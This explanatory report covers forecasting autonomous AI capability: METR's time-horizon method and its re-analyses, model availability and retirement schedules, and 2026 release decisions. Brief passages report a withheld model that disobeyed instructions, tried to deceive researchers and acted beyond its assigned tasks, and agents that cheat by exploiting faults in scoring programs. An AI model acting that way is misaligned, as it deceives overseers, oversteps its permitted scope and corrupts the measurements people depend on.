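# Forecasting what autonomous AI can do: trends, indicators and planning

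## What is being forecast, and why model names are a poor basis for plans

Capability forecasting means estimating which tasks AI systems will be able to complete by a given date, how reliably and at what cost. A ministry deciding which clerks to retrain needs such an estimate, and so does a firm about to sign a five-year bookkeeping contract, because both decisions will outlast the AI products now on sale.

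Most of these estimates concern agents. An agent is an AI model with tools (a browser, a command line, access to files) that runs in a loop. The model picks a step, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step, without a person directing each one. The software around the model is called the scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the scaffold gives the model tools and "manages the interaction loop."

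An AI system's capability depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software framework it runs in. When METR switched frameworks for its tests, it ran five models under both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reports that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old framework. The difference almost vanished on a newer set of tasks, so the effect is neither large nor constant.

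The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Some models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service that the maker or a partner runs. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone with the hardware can download the model's parameters and run it, and the maker cannot take it back. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

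Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models solve nearly all of its tasks, and it can then no longer distinguish between them. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent has an even chance of completing. Since May, it has marked any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

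### Four questions about one task

Someone who asks whether AI "can do" a job may be asking any of these:

- Feasible: can any existing system do it?
- Available: can this organisation get such a system?
- Usable: is the system reliable and cheap enough for the work?
- Permitted: do the law, the contracts and the organisation's own rules allow it?

A company of 200 people might want an agent to move its accounts to new software. The agent would have to export the old ledger, match every old account to a new one, carry over suppliers, unpaid invoices and tax codes, and then explain each difference between the old and new totals.

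Tests of the strongest models are only partial evidence of whether this is feasible. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. The accounts involve both kinds of work. A program can check that the totals agree to the cent, but perhaps only one person in the finance department knows whether an odd entry from 2019 is a mistake or a deliberate adjustment.

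Availability depends on whom the AI company chooses to sell to, in which countries, and on which price plans. These choices can change within weeks. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included the model in its subscriptions only until 22 June. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), subscribers would then have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to include it in subscriptions again.

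Usability depends partly on how errors add up over a task. Suppose the migration takes 40 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 96%. An agent that can do every step may therefore still need a person to check its work, and the cost of using the agent should include that checking.

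The AI itself may be the smaller expense. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. If the agent reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million, the job costs $1,250 at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The same number of tokens would have cost $250 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 and $500 in December, because an introductory price expired, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

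A company may also not be allowed to use a particular model on its data. The ledger, for example, contains salaries and bank details. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or a model at least as capable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and some companies' contracts with their own clients will forbid that. Other companies must process data inside one country. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 list in-region processing in Canada and Japan for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only global, US and EU endpoints for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. A firm that must process its data in Canada might have to use the older model.

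Plans go wrong when planners confuse the answer to one question with the answer to another. If the company's lawyers block the project over data retention, the board may conclude that agents cannot yet handle accounts. If the provider then changed its terms, the obstacle would disappear and the board would have no plan ready. The opposite mistake is to see a demonstration and budget for the savings. Feasibility is the steadiest of the four, since a lab that has trained a capable model still knows how to do it, while the other three can reverse overnight.

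### Three release decisions in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, nearly all without human steering. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone.

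Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a public version of a model that Anthropic had considered too disruptive for any existing safeguards. The same day, Anthropic put Mythos Preview on its list of models due for retirement. A two-year plan written in April that depended on who had access to Mythos Preview was out of date by midsummer.

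Fable 5's availability depends on the task, however. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic sent questions on cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice when this happened. So the company with the accounts to move could buy Mythos-class work from June, but a security firm that wanted to test its clients' defences could not use the public model and had to apply for special access. Anthropic widened that access in October into three tiers for qualifying professionals.

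OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but never released it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement in work without human assistance. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September because the model fell short of its safety standards, according to a New York Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

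In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). A company that had scheduled a project around GPT-6.1 Astra could not start it in October, but one that had only expected OpenAI to sell a stronger Astra model by the end of the year was right. Planners could not have told from the name that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released, since OpenAI did release other models numbered 6.1, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

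These cases show that withholding a model is weak evidence about what customers will be able to buy a year later, although they do not prove that a withheld model will always have a public successor within a few months.

### How long a model stays in service

Developers also retire the models they do release, usually to free computing capacity for newer ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models and lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, typically a year after release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that it may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. It may shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Under Google Cloud's *Model versions*, Google announces a model's retirement date once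 a newer stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before that date.

The dates below come from the three companies' lists and release notes. Service life is the time from the release date, or the date in the version's name, to the day the company stops serving the model.

| Model | From | Until | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
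| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | almost 15 months | 2 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | almost 16 months | over 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 1 month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 2 months | 2 weeks |

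Planners can assume that a mainstream model will usually last 12 to 21 months, though some fall outside that range. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when OpenAI retires it in January 2027. Specialised variants are retired sooner. METR published a measurement of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's last day as 23 July 2026, about eight months later. Gemini 4 Argon was Google's most capable model at release, and Google will replace it nine weeks after that.

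The published rules don't always predict even how much notice customers will get. GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, half of OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. In September 2026 Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice, but on 2 November it deprecated two of them, with effect from 1 December. A model can also run past its earliest listed end date. The December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave February 2026 as that date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ran until June.

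A model's retirement date also depends on where the customer buys access. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Anthropic's Claude models on their platforms. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from its consumer product in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but will keep serving it to developers until April 2027.

Providers sometimes keep a model's name but change the model behind it. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers' software keeps working with the old name in its settings. When Google does the same with Gemini 4 Argon, it expects the substitute may use more tokens on complex tasks, which would raise both the bill and the waiting time. Naming the successor in a plan is no safer. In August 2026 OpenAI advised GPT-5 users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but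 by mid-November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol to them.

### When the exact version does matter

The particular model version still matters for some purposes. A contract has to say what the supplier will deliver and at what price, and "a model of roughly this ability" is hard to enforce. The version matters even more in regulated fields. A hospital that has tested a triage tool on 5,000 past patients has evidence about one model in one scaffold, and if the provider swaps the model, that evidence no longer applies to the tool in use. Even if the new model scores better on average, it may fail on different patients.

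Developers often run into this. On OpenAI's developer forum, one asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until another model behaved the same way, and another worried about voice agents that depended on predictable output. OpenAI has sometimes agreed to such requests. In 2025 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it because some subscribers needed more time to move their work. OpenAI (2026) gave this explanation when it announced the model's final withdrawal.

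Retiring models also makes research harder. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the rest were no longer public, and others needed large changes to the scaffold or had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. For the oldest models, METR had to join its old estimates to the new ones. Anthropic lists as a downside of retirement that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies.

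An organisation that needs a fixed version of a model may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI after the model's shutdown date. An open-weight model is more durable if the organisation keeps a copy and can run it. This condition matters because a hosting company may also drop the model. DigitalOcean, which hosts Meta's Llama models among others, gives 14 days' notice before doing so.

A forecast does not need to name a model. The contract or validation file can record the model version and the date it is likely to become unavailable. The plan can state the capability, for instance that by mid-2028 the company will be able to buy an agent that moves a ledger of 50,000 entries for less than $5,000, including human checking. That claim stays meaningful when models are replaced, and it can turn out to be false.

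The evidence for such claims comes from timed tests of agents, scores that combine many benchmarks, and how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. Records of agents at work and studies of the finished product show how much of the measured ability carries over to real work. Forecasters use all of this evidence, and the accuracy of their past predictions helps readers judge the new ones.

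## Timed-task tests: the length of work that agents can finish

The most widely shared timed-task test produces METR's time horizon, which rates agents by the length of the work they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together. A score in hours also puts very different models on one scale, from those that can finish two-second tasks to those that can finish two-hour ones.

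### How METR times people and agents

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take a person between one minute and 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the agent has to work out from samples how data files are converted to a new format, then write a program that converts them. The last seven were research problems in machine learning, each set at eight hours.

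The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70, so one slow worker has less influence on the geometric mean. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded, and the mean excludes the failed attempts. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

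METR then tests the agents. It first tries a new model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. On the main set, METR now runs the agent six times per task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a success or failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for instance, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

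An agent can also get a passing score by cheating, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the score. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some releases. Its public list of models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

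### From success rates to hours

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. METR knows t for every task and whether each run succeeded, and finds the h and β that best fit those results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

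With task length in base-2 logarithms, β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR also gives less weight to similar tasks. It weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine variants of a task count as three.

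GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how the curve works. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relayed METR's original figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 at 80%. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes 2.454 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.565.

| Success rate | Log-odds | Doublings below 2 h 17 min | Task length |
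|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.45 | 25 min |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.21 | under 4 min |
| 99% | 4.60 | 8.13 | about 30 s |

The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. The curve is shallow, so the agent has a real chance of finishing tasks several times longer than its horizon but is dependable only on tasks many times shorter.

The last two rows are extrapolations and could be well off. They are based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found almost no increase in difficulty between two and 30 minutes.

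METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for related reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result more. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, a perfect agent would score 99%.

Planners who need reliable agents can still use the 80% figure. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, planners who need more reliability will have to wait longer for a usable agent, but they can estimate how much longer. For example, an 80% horizon that is one-fifth of the 50% horizon needs 2.3 doublings to reach the present 50% horizon.

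### Reading a time horizon

GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long the work takes a human, not how long the agent worked. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one attempt and look up less information. Anyone who needs the elapsed time or the cost of a job has to measure those separately.

GPT-5's even chance of success on tasks of about two hours was an average across tasks. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that reruns a failed job will therefore often see it fail again. A trial on several of the company's own jobs would show which ones the agent can do, which no published horizon shows.

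METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields METR has found similar exponential growth but different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent with an eight-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of minutes in some other kind of office work, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day.

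The test tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents scored lower on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. This is some evidence that the trend holds outside the test, even where the length of task that agents can finish differs. The evidence is limited because every task in the comparison was still scored automatically.

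The people METR times are new to the project, which greatly affects the measured task lengths. On a small set of real issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

So a manager can't directly compare an experienced employee's estimate of how long a job takes with a published horizon. If an accountant who has kept a firm's books for ten years says that matching the old ledger accounts to the new ones takes a day, the task might be one to four working weeks long by METR's measure. That range assumes that accounting resembles software in this respect, and it is based on a comparison that covered only a few software issues.

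A task's length also has to come from its difficulty, not repetition. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the previous ones can understand. By this rule, matching 50,000 ledger entries one by one is a short task, while explaining why the final totals disagree may be a long one.

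### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots the horizon of each frontier model against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

If the date is in days, b is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1 / b. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This is the source of the well-known seven-month figure. Over that period the horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly 12 doublings.

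Part of the gain came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by the later model o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, but these were on harder tasks, since o1 had solved the easier ones.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend line more than any single horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for AI relative to their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the line moves up without getting steeper. An independent re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), supports this view. It found that doubling times barely changed under different treatments of the human times, while the horizons changed much more.

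Some errors change the slope of the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they found a doubling time of about 70 days. That benchmark's human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Compared with the times METR's contractors took, the estimates were too low, mainly for the easiest problems. Weak models solve mostly easy problems, so their horizons came out too short and later growth looked too fast.

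The doubling time also determines how far an error in the measured horizons shifts a forecast date. Suppose every horizon is ten times too long for a company's work. The company would have to wait 3.3 doublings longer than the chart implies, which is 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 12 months if they double every 3.6 months.

### A larger suite and its ceiling

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

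The new suite changed METR's results for models it had already tested. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, so the 2 hours 17 minutes in the example above comes from the old suite. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because recent models rose and older ones fell, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the steeper trend to a slightly different mix of tasks.

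The trend line's starting year matters even more. On the new suite, horizons doubled every 131 days if the line starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. If it starts in 2019, the doubling time is still about 196 days.

The long tasks were the weak point because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

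By February 2026, the suite had few tasks left that Claude Opus 4.6 failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails in order to find the length at which it fails half the time.

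METR issued its 16-hour warning on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A point above 16 hours shows that a model is strong, but not how much stronger it is than another model above 16 hours. A doubling time calculated from such points would therefore mean little.

The next month, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and the tasks were again too easy to set an upper bound on its ability. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. It also concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

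Adding longer tasks is expensive. For three people to complete a 40-hour task, METR must pay for at least 120 hours of expert work. If about half of attempts succeed, as with its earlier testers, it would have to pay for closer to 240 hours for that one task.

Cotra raises the deeper problem that very long tasks may not be single tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the one before. But a month of software work usually divides into parts, and a project of several person-years nearly always does. If long projects were only bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing the parts.

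Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers with no view of the whole might take two months. But when agents' measured horizons were still in hours, they had already written a C compiler and a web browser from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. This measure would grow more slowly for work that divides easily and give about the same result as the current one for work that has to happen in sequence.

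### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review.

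Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from The Information. The table compares the new doubling time with earlier ones and shows how much task length would grow in a year at each rate.

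| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, models from 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original suite, models from 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two results from January's suite, so the table does not show a steady acceleration from top to bottom. The update shows that growth continued at a rate in this range after the old tasks had become too easy to measure it. Newsroom America's summary says that the original chart already showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 figure was seven months, and four months is close to the January 2026 result.

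A time horizon of about a working week is consistent with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon rises from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to about 37 hours ten months later. With a doubling time of seven months, it would have reached only about 14 hours.

A 40-hour horizon needs the same conversions for planning as a shorter one. If it is the 50% horizon and the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons holds, the 80% horizon is about eight hours and should reach 40 hours about eight months later. Based on the gap between contractors and maintainers, a person who already knows the project might need between two and eight hours for the 40-hour task. Both ratios come from much shorter tasks, and the second from only a handful of them, so they are better used as rough corrections than as forecasts.

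At the new rate, the frontier horizon would pass 167 hours, or one month of human work, about seven months after it passed 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues had projected that it would reach one month in mid-2029 on the long-run trend, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. So far, growth has been closer to the faster trend.

### Tasks that call for judgement

Much professional work has no automatic check like those in METR's older suites. For example, nobody can tell quickly whether a new research direction was the right choice. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to appear, so models may improve faster on checkable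 tasks than on others.

METR had already seen signs of such a gap. In follow-up work to the 2025 paper, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Mythos 5 did well on the hardest software tasks, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize.

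The November update tested judgement directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are nevertheless improving at evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best rating was "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts could both be right if a borderline design is just good enough to pass but not good enough for METR to use.

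These results are weaker evidence than the time horizons. A rating such as "borderline" has no unit, so nobody can fit a doubling time to it or measure how much better a useful design would be. The judges were also specialists in the field and may have set a higher standard than an ordinary employer would. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees delegate.

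A planner can therefore forecast more confidently when agents will handle the checkable part of a job than when they will handle the rest. In the move to new accounting software, the agent's ability to make the totals agree should improve roughly in line with the horizon, after allowing for the different field. The planner needs a separate forecast for whether it will recognise that an odd entry from 2019 was deliberate. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

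## Re-analyses of the time-horizon trend

METR publishes its test results, so others can refit the trend under different assumptions. The two results that matter to planners are the level (the horizon of a particular model) and the doubling time. Most re-analyses change the level substantially but the doubling time only slightly. The exceptions matter most to anyone who extends the trend beyond the tasks METR has timed.

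### Uncertain human times

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although some lengths come from very few successful attempts and others from a researcher's estimate. In the robustness check of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, and the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.

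The horizons were less stable. If METR's group as a whole worked faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ from one another, which is a lot, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size would move a forecast date by about five months.

ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. Someone who gives up on a task after three hours would have needed more than three hours to finish it, but METR's averages exclude these attempts. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, defended the omission in a January 2026 note from METR (2026), writing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

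If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and real growth is faster than the chart implies. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. If the underestimate grew steadily from nothing on one-minute tasks to a factor of two on 16-hour tasks, the range between them would span 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 119.

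### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026 and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here, α is the AI model's ability, t is the human time, and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) that never falls. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's with a single slope shared by all models.

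The statisticians also fitted a fuller version based on item-response theory, a method used in designing exams. It uses the same answers to estimate both the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty. In this version, two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

Both versions show f nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI model that could do three-minute tasks was therefore close to doing 30-minute ones. Getting from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger improvement, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

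To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same, so the correction changes past estimates more than current ones.

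The paper does not dispute the exponential growth. The statisticians rescaled their ability scores and plotted them over METR's chart. The rescaled scores nearly matched METR's points, and did so more closely than the statisticians' own corrected horizons. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The finding is more troubling for extrapolation. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line with task length after that. Horizons could jump from a week to a month with little real improvement in the models if difficulty levels off again, or stall while the models keep getting better if it rises steeply.

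### METR's own corrections

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted success curves. The method had included regularisation, a penalty that in this case favoured shallow curves. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so this had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

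Alexander Barry described the error in a note for METR and then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data. The table shows how these analyses change the horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another shape of success curve | down by up to 35% | up by as much as 100% |
| Drop the public tasks | within 5–10% for most models, down 40% for Opus 4.6 | down for most recent models |
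| Correct for noise in task lengths | down about 30% (0–60% is possible) | up about 20% (0–50% is possible) |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | down 10–15% | smaller change |

The shape of the curve matters because AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks. The logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower. Barry showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. The change improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

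Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell 40% when the public tasks were excluded, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

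With only private tasks and a correction for noise, the standard model gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of METR's published interval. Barry warns against relying on the exact figure. The reduction from 12 hours is about 1.2 doublings, or another five months at one doubling every 131 days.

These corrections lower the newest models most, so they flatten the recent trend somewhat. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. A line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.7 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and 5.5 months if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. This crude check uses only two models, but it suggests that the recent doubling time is less certain than ErnestScribbler's 10% implies.

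Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. Using different tasks often doubles or halves a horizon.

### What changes the doubling time

Replacing the logistic curve changes the estimated doubling time little. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* used isotonic regression, which assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. Across 18 models, 80% horizons doubled every 111 to 121 days, and a measure based on the whole curve doubled about every 130 days.

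Redefining the horizon can greatly change its growth rate. Because people also fail long tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives the human success rates little weight because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If many gave up early, the comparison makes the AI models look better than they are, particularly on the longest tasks.

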